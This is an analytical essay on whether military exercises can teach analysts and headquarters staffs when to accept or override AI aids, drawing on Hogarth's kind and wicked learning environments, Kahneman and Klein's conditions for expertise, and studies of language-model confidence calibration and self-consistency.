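# Kind and Wicked Learning Environments: Can Military Exercises Teach When to Rely on AI Aids?

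## The decision to accept or override an AI aid, and what an exercise is

Does practice in military exercises make people better at knowing when an AI aid is wrong? An AI aid is software that gives a person a label, an estimate or a plan, which the person may accept or reject. Armed forces have begun to give such software to analysts and headquarters staffs. They have long used exercises to teach what soldiers cannot safely learn in battle, and exercises seem a natural way to teach this skill too, although people do not always learn from experience. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment kind when what people observe while learning matches what will matter later, and wicked when it does not, and an exercise could be either.

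Military staffs already use these aids. At African Lion 2026, a US-led exercise in Morocco, personnel in an operations centre used Maven, a Palantir platform that sorts battlefield data and helps commanders decide what to target. An officer quoted in CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) said one decision took three minutes and might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. His account covers only one drill, and a human still approved the target. Maven is also used outside exercises. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026), the Joint Staff has it, as do the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations.

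### Two cases

The aid in Case A is software that marks each vehicle in drone imagery and labels it, for example as a tank or a truck. An analyst then accepts or changes the label.

Case B is a language model that helps a headquarters staff plan. It drafts courses of action, the candidate plans that a staff compares before a commander chooses, and estimates what the enemy intends. The US Army has an experimental system that does the drafting, COA-GPT, a testbed for generating and comparing plans. The Army's research laboratory took it to a large experiment at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026, according to *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, published by the military's news service, DVIDS.

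The cases differ in whether anyone can establish afterwards that the aid was wrong. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, points out that operators can in principle verify a vehicle label, even if they are unsure of it at the time. A plan is harder to judge, because a failed plan may have been the best available and a successful one may have rested on a spurious correlation. Estimates of enemy intent fall somewhere between the two. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists "What will the enemy do?" among the questions whose uncertainty nobody can fully remove. If a model gives a northern attack a 70% chance and the enemy comes from the south, the estimate may still have been good.

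### The four outcomes

Where the advice does have a right answer, each decision to accept or override it ends in one of four ways. The names in the table come from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), with the more common terms in brackets.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person accepts** | Correct adherence | Detrimental adherence (over-reliance) |
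| **The person overrides** | Detrimental overriding (under-reliance) | Corrective overriding |

Corrective overriding does not guarantee a correct answer. An analyst may strike out "tank" and write "truck" over what is really a rocket launcher.

An alternative scheme starts from what the person thought before seeing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as switching away from a right answer after seeing wrong advice. This isolates the aid's effect on the person's judgment, which the table above cannot do. However, the scheme gives no information about reliance when the person and the aid agree from the start. It also needs a recorded first answer, which does not exist if the label is already on the screen when the analyst first looks.

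Both schemes count reliance, which is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. Lee and See (2004) drew this distinction in *Trust in Automation*, and most later work follows it. *The more you know* (2019), a pair of driving-simulator studies, quotes their definition of trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goal" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Lee and See argue that trust influences reliance, particularly when people cannot fully understand the machine. But an analyst who distrusts the aid may still accept its labels because forty more images are waiting. Questionnaires are also not enough to assess reliance. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in industrial tasks, measured participants' stated willingness to rely on a system later separately from their acceptance of particular recommendations. A staff that reports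 more trust after an exercise may be no better at identifying bad advice.

Lee and See add that reliance is often a matter of degree. In Case B, for example, a staff can keep a draft plan's route, rewrite its timings and throw out its estimate of the enemy. It is then unclear whether to record the decision as an acceptance or an override.

The skill in question is narrower than reliance as a whole. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, adopts a two-part definition of appropriate reliance: people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice, and they act on the difference. The first part, done case by case, is discrimination. Someone can come to rely on an aid more, or less, without getting better at discrimination.

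### Case A in numbers

In an invented example, an analyst has 200 images of vehicles to label. The vehicles are in clear view in 160 images and camouflaged in the other 40. The aid correctly labels 95% of the clear images and 70% of the camouflaged ones. Working alone, the analyst correctly labels 85% of the clear images and 80% of the camouflaged ones.

| Correct labels (invented figures) | Clear, of 160 | Camouflaged, of 40 | Total, of 200 |
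|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst accepts every label | 152 | 28 | 180 |
| Analyst works alone | 136 | 32 | 168 |
| Analyst accepts on clear images only | 152 | 32 | 184 |

The best of these policies beats both the aid and the analyst, which is the aim of most such pairings. In experiments, pairings often fall short of this aim. Mishra and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments where people working with an AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone.

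An analyst who knows when to override the aid will label only 4 more images correctly per batch of 200, on average, than one who accepts everything. The two policies give identical results on the clear images, so an analyst can learn which is better only from the 40 camouflaged ones, and on most of those the analyst and the aid agree. If they err independently and there are only two possible labels, they will disagree on about 15, with the analyst right on nine or ten and the aid on five or six. Chance can easily hide a difference that small. In nearly one batch in five, even an analyst who learned the correct label for every image would find that overriding on the camouflaged ones did no better than accepting everything.

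The count also gives every error the same weight. If one of those four images shows a bus labelled "tank", that image may matter more than the other 199.

An analyst who always knew whether to believe the aid or their own judgment would be right whenever either was, and could in principle score about 196 on the same assumptions. The camouflage rule achieves a quarter of that possible gain over accepting everything. Achieving the rest would require cues that identify individual errors, and such cues may not exist.

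General scepticism, on the other hand, lowers the score. If an instructor warns the analyst not to trust the machine too much, and the analyst responds by overriding 40 labels at random, the expected score falls to about 178, below that of the analyst who accepted everything. The best policy also overrides 40 labels, so the loss comes entirely from which labels the analyst chose. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) gives a way to measure this kind of loss separately. It compares a person's score with the best score anyone could reach at the same level of reliance, by judging perfectly on each case whether the AI or the human was more likely to be right. The gap between the two scores is the loss from failing to discriminate between cases, and the remaining loss comes from relying on the AI too much or too little overall.

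The share of recommendations that people follow is therefore a poor measure of skill. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which people who follow the same share of recommendations can have any accuracy from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which recommendations they reject.

People can change how much they rely on an aid without getting better at telling when it is right. Mishra and colleagues had 240 participants judge used-car prices with an aid's help, and showed some of them the aid's separate assessments from the photographs and from the specifications. When the two assessments agreed, these participants followed the aid more, although the experimenters had fixed its accuracy at 75% whether or not the assessments agreed. When the assessments conflicted, seeing the conflict did not change how much participants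 followed the aid. Pricing used cars is very different from making decisions about armoured vehicles, but a trainer who saw only the rise in acceptance could easily mistake it for learning.

### Kinds of exercise

The U.S. Army field manual *FM 7-0, Training* (2021) describes exercises as scenario-driven events that train several tasks at several levels of command, and it lists fifteen types. Analysts and staffs could work with an AI aid in a live exercise, a simulator drill, a command-post exercise or a wargame, and the practice they got would vary considerably with the setting.

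In a live exercise, real people operate real equipment in the field. A field training exercise, for example, sets a unit of platoon to brigade size against an actual or simulated opposing force. The U.S. Army's *Training fact sheet* (2024) ranks live training as the closest to combat and the most effective, but also describes it as demanding in land, time, fuel and repairs. For Case A, a live exercise would mean flying a drone over a training area with real vehicles under real nets. One of the field manual's worked examples includes an automation failure, in which evaluators take away an artillery platoon's digital fire control and its soldiers have to compute the firing data by hand. This teaches them to work without a machine. Recognizing a wrong answer from a machine that is still running is a different skill, because that failure is not as obvious as a dead screen.

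A simulator drill is a form of what the Army calls virtual training, in which real people operate simulated or actual systems. The U.S. Army's *Training Fact Sheet* (2023) gives the example of rifle shooting, in which soldiers learn to hold the weapon steady, then fire at simulated targets in a trainer, and only then go to the range. The Army treats the simulator as preparation for live training, not a replacement. In Case A, an analyst could work through a few hundred stored images in a sitting, each labeled by the aid, and so make more decisions than any live exercise could offer.

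A command-post exercise trains a headquarters. The commander and staff work on their usual systems, while a computer simulation typically stands in for the units they command. Operators in response cells control the simulated units, and the simulation reports effects and damage. A simpler version uses a master scenario events list, a chronological script of events to which the staff must respond. The warfighter exercise is more demanding and pits a division or corps against a live adversary who chooses their own moves. Case B is set in a command-post exercise, where the staff asks a model to predict the enemy's next move. The format matters because a script already contains that move, whereas a live adversary may not have chosen it yet.

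A wargame centres on its players' decisions. There is no single agreed definition, but the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) uses a working definition of a scenario-based model of warfare in which events affect the players' decisions and those decisions affect events. The *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, from NATO Allied Command Transformation, separates wargames from exercises by what the organisers want from participants. People in an exercise are generally evaluated on how well they follow their training, plans and procedures, whereas wargame players are free to make their own decisions and fail safely. The British handbook distinguishes the two less firmly and accepts that a large multinational exercise can be a wargame. A wargame also needs a way to determine the outcome of each decision, which may be an expert umpire, a consensus among the players, a computer model or a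 fixed set of rules.

AI can also do part of this work. DVIDS's *More than a buzzword* describes a one-day wargame at the Army's staff college in which 32 students tested courses of action and an AI agent wrote about a page and a half of results for each move. They played nine turns, compared with about two a day in a dice-driven game. The students got more practice, but the consequences came from the same sort of software that a staff in Case B would be learning to judge.

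### The after-action review

Soldiers learn from an exercise in the after-action review, a guided discussion that units hold during pauses in the event and at its end. The field manual sets out four steps, in which participants go over what was supposed to happen, establish what did happen, determine what was right or wrong with it, and work out how to do the task to standard next time. A facilitator asks open questions and lets the soldiers find the answers. In a formal review, the commander of the opposing force explains his plan and actions, so a staff can learn what its enemy was trying to do, which few staffs can count on in war. Informal reviews need far less preparation. In lane training, where a small unit repeats the same task along a set course, they give immediate feedback that leaders can use on the next run, according to the U.S. Army's *TMD publishes training circular to augment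 FM and ADP 7-0* (2025).

The manual tells facilitators to emphasise the Army's standard for the task over success or failure, and to avoid turning the review into a critique. That suits a platoon attack, for which the Army has written standards, but reviewing an accept-or-override decision requires a record of what the aid recommended, what the person did with the recommendation, and the ground truth, which is the correct answer known independently of both. Facilitators keep timed notes of events, actions and observations. An override may show up in these notes because somebody usually has to speak or type, but an analyst who lets a wrong label stand does nothing an observer could see.

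Software may soon help with the record. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*, reported plans for wargames in which Marines and other service members will face an AI-controlled adversary and have a review tool that includes a large language model. Players who use the tool will also have to decide whether to accept or override its output about their own performance.

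## Hogarth's distinction between kind and wicked learning environments

The terms kind and wicked come from Hogarth's *Educating Intuition* (2001), a book about where intuition comes from and when people can trust it. Hogarth introduced wicked environments with a story by the medical author Lewis Thomas. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells it. A physician in a New York hospital in the early twentieth century was known for spotting typhoid fever early. He thought the appearance of the tongue revealed the disease, so he felt each patient's tongue before making his forecast. He was always right, because his hands carried typhoid from one patient to the next, and every new case would have strengthened his faith in the method.

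### From accurate feedback to matching settings

Hogarth originally defined the two environments by their feedback. In *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition* (2002), he wrote that people in a kind environment receive accurate and timely feedback on their judgements. In a wicked one, the feedback is missing or misleading, and people can grow confident in judgements that are often wrong. He traced the idea to his 1978 paper with Hillel Einhorn, which showed that people's own actions can distort the feedback they get, even in fairly simple tasks.

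Hogarth (2003), in *Educar la intuición*, compared a weather forecaster with a physician in a busy emergency room. The forecaster soon finds out whether she was right, and her forecasts don't change the weather. The physician sees how patients respond at first, but not after they go home or move to another ward. His treatment also affects the patient, and therefore the feedback on his diagnosis.

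The same essay describes a second danger, unrelated to bad feedback, that arises when people learn in one setting and use what they learned in another. People who move abroad, for example, find that some of what they learned about how to behave in their home culture no longer applies.

By 2015, Hogarth and colleagues had come to define a kind environment as one where the learning setting matches the target setting. A person acquires information in the learning setting and uses it in the target setting to predict or choose. They note a precedent in the 1903 theory of Edward Thorndike, who looked for "identical elements" in the settings where people learn a skill and where they use it.

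Under the earlier definition, an observer could judge whether an exercise was kind or wicked by watching it and checking whether trainees received prompt, accurate feedback. Under the 2015 definition, an exercise with flawless feedback can still be wicked, so the observer also has to know something about the operation the trainees are preparing for.

The newer definition also has no obvious place for late feedback, though it can treat missing or misleading feedback as a gap or distortion in what the learner sees. If trainers gave analysts the correct labels six months after an exercise, the information might match the operation perfectly, but the analysts would have forgotten the images. Soyer and Hogarth keep both conditions in a newspaper article, where they argue that tennis players learn the right lessons because feedback is immediate, abundant and accurate, and because the ball and the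 court will be the same tomorrow. Analysts would also need both conditions to learn when to override an aid.

### Six ways an exercise can relate to an operation

Hogarth and colleagues distinguish six relations between the two settings. They illustrate each with a personnel manager who uses a test to choose job candidates and learns about the test from how past candidates turned out. The table pairs each of their examples with an invented exercise and operation.

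| Relation | The personnel manager | The exercise (learning setting) | The operation (target setting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match (kind) | Test scores predict job performance perfectly | The aid mislabels every camouflaged vehicle and no others | The aid does the same |
| Approximate match (kind) | Test scores predict performance imperfectly | The aid mislabels about 30% of camouflaged vehicles, in a random sample of last month's images | Next month's images, over the same ground and with about the same error rate |
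| Missing cases (wicked) | Low scorers never got the job, so the manager never saw how they would have done | Trainers use only images whose correct label they know | Many images show vehicles that are very hard to identify |
| Surplus cases (wicked) | The best graduates have stopped applying, and the manager does not know it | Some vehicles are in clear view and some are camouflaged | The enemy camouflages everything |
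| Distorted cases (wicked) | High scorers get special treatment, such as excellent mentors, which makes the test look better than it is | Controllers send the simulated enemy wherever the staff has prepared to meet it | The enemy chooses its own route |
| Nothing in common (wicked) | The manager judges candidates by their looks, which have no bearing on performance | Trainers plant errors by hand and give them all low confidence scores | The aid's real errors have ordinary confidence scores |

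In an approximate match, the settings differ only by chance, so more practice helps because the differences average out. In the four wicked relations, the differences are systematic, so more practice may not help at all. An analyst could label ten thousand vehicles parked in the open without learning how the aid performs on camouflaged ones.

Missing cases are hard to avoid because trainers can mark an answer only if they know the correct label. A drill built from old drone footage will therefore tend to leave out the vehicles that nobody could identify, and the aid probably makes most of its mistakes on those vehicles.

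An exercise that contains everything in the operation plus surplus cases can be wicked for one lesson and kind for another, because the surplus cases change the aid's average accuracy. In the earlier example of 200 images, the aid was right 90% of the time overall but only 70% of the time on camouflaged vehicles, where the analyst working alone was right 80% of the time. Suppose the enemy now camouflages everything. An analyst who learned that the aid is right 90% of the time, and so accepts every label, will get about 140 of the next 200 images right, compared with 160 working alone. An analyst who learned to treat camouflaged vehicles separately, and so labels them without the aid, will still get about 160 right.

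Distorted cases include self-fulfilling prophecies. Suppose a language model forecasts an attack from the north, and the staff accepts the forecast and moves its defences there. The controllers want the staff to practise a defensive battle, so they have the simulated enemy attack from the north, and the forecast comes true because the staff accepted it.

The typhoid physician also belongs in this class. Hogarth and colleagues do not classify his case, but they put self-fulfilling prophecies in this class, and he caused the outcomes he was learning from. His forecasts would have kept succeeding as long as he kept touching tongues. He was wrong about the link between the tongue's appearance and the disease. To discover this, he would have had to make forecasts for patients whose tongues he had looked at but not touched.

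People can also cut their own learning short. In the hot stove effect, someone drops an option after an early bad result and so never finds out that it usually works. A staff that stops consulting its AI aid after one bad forecast would be an example.

Hogarth and colleagues argue that if the environment was kind, any error must come from the person, whereas in a wicked environment features of the task can explain it. For example, an analyst who accepts a wrong label on a camouflaged truck may have reasoned well from an exercise that contained no camouflaged trucks.

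### What wicked does not mean

A hard task can have a kind learning environment. In a passage from the 2001 book quoted in Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked*, Hogarth uses the professional tennis player's environment as his model of a kind one. A kind environment also need not be lenient. *Learning From Feedback* (Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues, 1991) reports five experiments on how the severity of penalties for errors affects people's performance in a repeated decision task. People did best when the penalties were moderate, and worse when they were very light or very heavy.

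A task's uncertainty is also separate from the kindness of its learning environment. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, treat the quality of feedback and the predictability of the task as two different limits on expertise. Weather forecasters cannot be sure that it will rain tomorrow, but when those in one study gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. Experienced bridge players were also almost perfectly calibrated. In contrast, people who toss a fair coin get instant, accurate feedback, and the odds stay the same, but they never learn to predict the next toss. Kahneman and Klein make regularity a separate condition because even a kind environment cannot produce a skill when there is nothing to learn.

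Poker resembles bridge in this respect. In Texas hold'em, a player who can see six cards, four of them hearts, has 9 chances in 46 of getting a fifth heart with the last card. These odds, about one in five, don't change over time. A player can learn them from a few hundred such hands, although the result of any single hand is weak evidence about whether it was wise to stay in. Poker is therefore an uncertain but kind environment for learning the odds of the cards. It is less kind for learning to read opponents, because a player who folds usually doesn't see what the other player held.

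A scripted drill can have the opposite problem. Suppose the script always has enemy scouts appear in the north before an attack from the north. The aid forecasts the attack, the staff accepts the forecast, and a controller confirms it within minutes. By the third run, nobody makes a mistake. The feedback is accurate and prompt, so the drill is kind by Hogarth's earlier definition. But a real enemy may send scouts north as a feint, and the staff will have learned to accept the forecast when it should doubt it. The drill is wicked only for that lesson. It may match the operation very well if its purpose is to teach the staff to log a forecast and pass it to the commander in the right format.

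Commoncog, a business publication, distinguishes wicked environments from ill-structured domains, in which the same concept takes very different forms from case to case. Heart attacks, for example, can present in many ways. The two properties are distinct, because a person might get good feedback on very varied cases or none on uniform ones. They are probably still related, because the more varied the cases, the less likely any exercise is to cover them all. Brooker (2019), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, makes a similar point in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* about large computer systems, which have too many possible states for anyone to have seen every one. He adds that in security, an attacker works hard to make the environment wicked. An enemy who discovered which vehicles the aid mislabels would have good reason to do the same.

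In 1973, before Hogarth used the word "wicked", the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber described "wicked problems", in which every case is unique, each solution tends to create a new problem, and people cannot tell which information matters until they try something. Their term refers to a type of problem, whereas Hogarth's refers to the relation between where people learn something and where they use it. Rebuilding a government after a war, for example, is a wicked problem. Labelling a truck is not a wicked problem, but an analyst can easily learn to do it in a wicked environment. The two ideas overlap if a problem really is unique, because no earlier experience can match it.

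### Building a kind setting on purpose

Hogarth and colleagues conclude from their framework that people should deliberately create kind environments. This is the basic argument for using exercises to teach people when to accept or override an AI aid's output.

Their main evidence comes from experiments with simulated experience, in which participants watch the outcomes of a random process one after another. Hogarth and Soyer (2010) report two such experiments in *Experiencing simulated outcomes*. In the first, people with different levels of statistical training answered seven well-known probability problems both with and without the simulation. According to the 2015 paper's summary of this line of work, people who had the simulated experience gave quite accurate, confident answers to problems that people typically get wrong.

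An invented example shows why this might work. Suppose one vehicle in 50 is a rocket launcher, and an aid flags 90% of the launchers and 5% of everything else. The chance that a flagged vehicle is a launcher is about 27%, because there are so many other vehicles for the aid to flag by mistake. Many people would guess a figure near 90%. An analyst who watches a few hundred flagged vehicles and learns what each one was will see, without using a formula, that only about a quarter are launchers.

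The experiments are weaker evidence for military training than for simulation in general. A textbook probability problem specifies the process that produces the outcomes, so a simulation can use that same process. A military trainer has to find out or guess what the operation is like. If only one vehicle in 500 is a launcher in the operation, fewer than 4% of flagged vehicles will be launchers, and analysts who trained on the first set of figures will trust the flag far too much.

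Exercises still give trainers a lot of control. Trainers who place the vehicles themselves know the ground truth and can reveal it at once. They can also repeat an error that an analyst might meet once a year on operations. Larrick and Feiler compare the kindest environments to video games, in which players make many decisions, get rapid and clear feedback, and lose little by failing. They add that flight simulators let pilots practise for a wide range of circumstances without suffering the consequences of their mistakes. The argument is stronger for Case A than for Case B. Trainers can photograph real vehicles under real nets, but they have to invent an enemy to train a staff to judge forecasts of enemy intent, and the staff may learn only how the trainers think.

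Warning trainees that war will be different may not be enough. According to Hogarth and Soyer (2016), in *Kind and Wicked Experience in Marketing Management*, many errors occur because people assume without noticing that the setting where they learned matches the one where they apply what they learned. But Hogarth and colleagues point out that even when people know that observations are missing, it is unclear how to correct for them. For example, an analyst who hears that the aid "may do worse in the field" does not know how much worse, or on which images.

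In 2003, Hogarth recommended that people choose or create the environments that form their intuitions, and that they seek feedback. The emergency physician, for example, could follow up a sample of his patients. Hogarth offered these guidelines as hypotheses drawn from a wide reading of the literature, and did not claim that anyone had validated them.

### Checking the match in advance

The distinction becomes circular if people call an exercise kind or wicked according to whether its trainees later succeed or fail. Hogarth and colleagues concede that kindness varies by degree, and that predictions can be worse in a very noisy kind environment than in some wicked ones. This is in tension with their claim that accurate judgement requires a kind environment, and it means that the label alone cannot predict how well people will do.

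However, a trainer can check a good deal before anyone fails. The 2001 book has a list, which Commoncog reproduces, of questions for anyone wondering whether to trust an intuition. They include how often the person has made this kind of judgement, whether the feedback was clear and immediate, whether the person's own actions could have biased it, and how much luck was involved.

Hogarth measured how often 24 business executives got feedback on their decisions. He texted them at random moments, four or five times a day for four to ten working days, and each time they reported their latest decision and any feedback on it. They had received or expected feedback on about 65% of their decisions, and about 35% of the feedback took a week or more to arrive. Hogarth was unsure how representative this convenience sample was, but exercise controllers could ask analysts and staff officers the same questions.

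Checking the match between the settings takes different questions, and trainers could write down the answers before the exercise starts:

- What share of vehicles is camouflaged in the exercise, and what share was in recent operations?
- Which images did the trainers leave out, and why?
- Will the operation use the same version of the aid?
- Do controllers change the enemy's moves to suit the staff's plan?
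- Do planted errors have anything in common that real errors lack?

The answers lead to testable predictions. If a drill contained no camouflaged vehicles, its trainees should do better than untrained analysts on new images of vehicles in the open, but no better on images of camouflaged ones. If they do better on both, the lack of camouflaged vehicles did not matter, and it was a mistake to call the drill wicked for that reason.

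Nobody can fully check future conditions, since the enemy may change its camouflage or the supplier may update the aid. Hogarth and colleagues regard changing environments as generally wicked, but allow that they can be kind if people can infer the pattern of change while learning, as they do with the seasons. Trainers could use this by updating the aid halfway through an exercise and letting analysts discover that it now makes different mistakes. This cannot prepare analysts for changes that the trainers have not thought of.

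## Kahneman and Klein's conditions, applied to an aid's errors

Even an exercise that closely matches an operation cannot teach people when to override an aid if the aid's errors follow no pattern a person could learn. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein described what has to be regular before experience can produce skill. They discussed professionals such as nurses and stockbrokers, who learn about patients and markets. An analyst who works with an AI aid has to learn about both vehicles and the aid.

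### Why two opposed schools agreed

Gary Klein came from naturalistic decision making, a school of research that studies how experienced people decide in the field. In the 1980s he and two colleagues found that fire commanders usually thought of only one option, imagined how it would play out, and acted on it if they saw no problem. The researchers had expected them to compare pairs of options. The school also has military origins. After the USS Vincennes, one of the US Navy's most advanced ships, mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the Navy started a research programme on decision making.

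Daniel Kahneman came from the heuristics-and-biases school, which looks for systematic errors in judgment. While serving in the Israeli military, he assessed candidates for officer training. He was confident that he could predict how each would do, and he stayed confident after figures from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value.

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both accepted Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings the answer out of memory. On this view, a nurse who senses that a baby is ill is recognising something, much as a child recognises a dog. From this they drew two conditions for skilled intuition. First, the environment must have high validity, meaning that identifiable cues have a stable relation to later events or to the results of actions. Second, people must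 have enough opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

Each school had been right about the professions it preferred to study. A burning building probably shows some sign before it collapses, and a fire commander sees many fires. A stock trader also gets plenty of practice, but any public information that predicted a share's future price would already be reflected in its current price, so the trader has no cue to learn.

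People cannot tell from how confident they feel whether they meet the conditions. Kahneman and Klein argue that confidence is a poor sign of accuracy because it often depends much more on whether the information is consistent than on how good it is. Several weak reports that repeat one another can make a person very sure. An analyst's strong feeling that a label is wrong is therefore weak evidence until someone has compared many such feelings with the correct labels.

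### War, politics and fractionated expertise

Kahneman and Klein name warfare, along with poker, as an environment that is both highly valid and substantially uncertain. In such environments, the best moves reliably improve the chance of success without guaranteeing it. Kahneman and Klein give the example of warfare in a single line, without arguing for it.

Kahneman and Klein are much more doubtful about long-term political forecasts. Philip Tetlock spent some fifteen years studying experts who made such forecasts and found them no more accurate than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible because large historical developments are too complex. However, forecasters who wait years for an answer also get very little feedback, so their failure alone cannot show whether there were no cues to learn or they only lacked the chance to learn them.

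Case B, the language model that helps a headquarters staff, could fall on either side, depending on the question. Whether an enemy battalion will cross a river tonight depends on bridges, fuel and daylight, and the staff can observe some of these. Whether the enemy government will accept a ceasefire next year is closer to the questions Tetlock studied.

Kahneman and Klein also report a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who sorted occupations by whether experienced people were good at them. He found expertise in livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and photo interpreters, among others, and poor performance in stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. The occupations where he found expertise tended to offer predictable outcomes, plenty of experience and good feedback, and the things people judged tended not to change.

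This fits the two cases well. In Case A, the truck in a photograph doesn't change while the analyst looks at it. In Case B, the staff officer estimates what an enemy will do, and the enemy can change plans and may be trying to mislead him. But Shanteau reviewed how well people did their own work, so his lists are not direct evidence of how well a photo interpreter would judge software that does the same work.

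Three professions (nurses, physicians and auditors) appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein use the term fractionated expertise for having real skill in some of a profession's tasks and little in others, which they believe is the norm. Auditors who are good with hard figures such as accounts receivable may do much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Intelligence analysts may get ample feedback on their short-term judgments but hardly any on their long-term ones, and the confidence they gain from the short-term feedback can carry over to the long-term judgments.

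Judging an aid is another task of this kind. An analyst who has labelled vehicles for ten years may still know very little about when the software confuses tanks with trucks. In Case B, an officer may be skilled at checking a draft plan's march timings but not at judging its estimate of enemy intent, even though both appear in the same document and in the same assured prose.

### Where the regularity has to be

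Validity, in Kahneman and Klein's sense, is a relation between cues and events in the world. To learn when to override an aid, a person needs cues that predict the aid's errors. Cues can predict events without predicting the aid's errors, and the reverse is also possible.

| | The aid's errors are predictable | The aid's errors are not predictable |
|---|---|---|
| **The world is predictable** | The aid mislabels vehicles under camouflage nets, and the analyst can see the nets | The aid mislabels an occasional vehicle in clear view, and nothing about those images sets them apart |
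| **The world is not predictable** | Nobody can reliably forecast where the enemy's reserve will be next week, but the aid does worst whenever its imagery is old | The aid forecasts whether a foreign government will fall within five years, and its misses show no pattern |

An aid's errors can be predictable even when war is not, so doubts about forecasting war do not settle whether a staff can learn when to rely on an aid. A staff that cannot forecast the enemy's movements could still learn to discount a forecast built on five-day-old imagery and to prefer that morning's patrol report. It could not learn to catch every wrong forecast, because many are wrong through bad luck, with no warning sign.

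When the world is predictable but the aid's errors are not, an analyst can still catch a mistake by recognizing that the vehicle in the image is a truck. This takes skill at identifying vehicles, and knowledge of the aid doesn't help. Overriding the aid also improves accuracy only if the analyst is the better judge. In the earlier example, the aid was right on 95% of clear images and the analyst on 85%, so an analyst who overrode the aid at every disagreement would lower accuracy on those images from 95% to 85%.

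If neither the aid's errors nor the staff's own are predictable, practice can't teach the staff which individual recommendations to accept. They can only compare their average performance with the aid's, and then accept all of its recommendations or none.

Even a reliable sign of error may be no reason to override the aid, because the person may go wrong on the same cases. Among cases with a given sign, let *a* be the share the aid gets right and *h* the share the person gets right working alone. Overriding improves accuracy when *h* is larger than *a*. In an invented example, fog cuts the aid's accuracy from 95% to 60% and the analyst's from 85% to 50%. The aid's error rate rises eightfold, yet the analyst should still accept its label or ask for another image. By contrast, after a ten-hour shift the aid is no worse than it was in the morning, but the analyst probably is, and should accept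 more labels.

### Stated confidence

Many aids can attach a confidence figure to their output, which would be the most convenient sign of whether the output is right. For language models, the quality of that figure depends heavily on the model. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, asking for an answer and the probability that it was right. Each model's score was the average squared gap between that probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so a lower score is better. A model that guessed among the four options and gave 25% every time would score about 0.19. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, and Opus clearly tended to give higher probabilities for its right answers than for its wrong ones. Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing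 at 25%. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was among its developer's newest, so a staff cannot assume that a newer model gives better confidence figures.

A confidence figure can also be badly wrong as a probability and still help distinguish likely successes from likely failures. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick unsolved mathematical conjectures and estimate its chance of resolving each one. Across the 87 conjectures in the main analysis, its estimates averaged 61.7%, but it resolved only nine (10.3%). It resolved three of the eight conjectures it had rated between 80% and 89%, but only two of the 42 it had rated below 60%. A randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

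Nine successes are too few to establish that ranking, and forecasting whether one will find a proof differs from judging an answer already given. Still, the result suggests that an analyst who takes the aid's "80%" at face value could go badly wrong, and would need to learn how often answers marked 80% are correct on this kind of image. The figure would then be a usable sign. Trainers who know the correct labels could teach this.

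Some models give the analyst no useful sign of when they are wrong. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. A headquarters that has to run its aid on its own hardware might well use a model of about this size. However, *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity contains a well-calibrated estimate of their accuracy, but that the confidence they state is almost unrelated to it. If so, engineers could make the stated confidence more informative, which the analyst could not do through practice.

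### Agreement across repeated queries

A user can also ask a model the same question several times and see whether the answer changes. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, in sets of 50 answers to the same question. Agreement within a set correlated only weakly with correctness (rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 is perfect).

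On graduate-level multiple-choice questions, the full GPT-4.1 model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those. Its majority answer was wrong in 52% of all cases, so a user could learn almost nothing from strong agreement about whether an answer was right. Agreement was more informative with a smaller model that reasoned step by step, whose majority answers were wrong 42% of the time overall and 28% of the time when agreement was strong. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, but Ding also found similar overconfidence at the top of the range in an exploratory check of three newer Claude models.

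*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) uses the term "self-consistent error" for a wrong answer that a model repeats in every sample. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, cite evidence that such errors do not become rarer as models grow. They also cite a comparison of more than 350 models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, so a second model is a weaker check than it appears. Zhang, Tang and colleagues call agreement "graded evidence, not certification", and in their own analysis it ranked right answers above wrong ones between 61% and 85% of the time.

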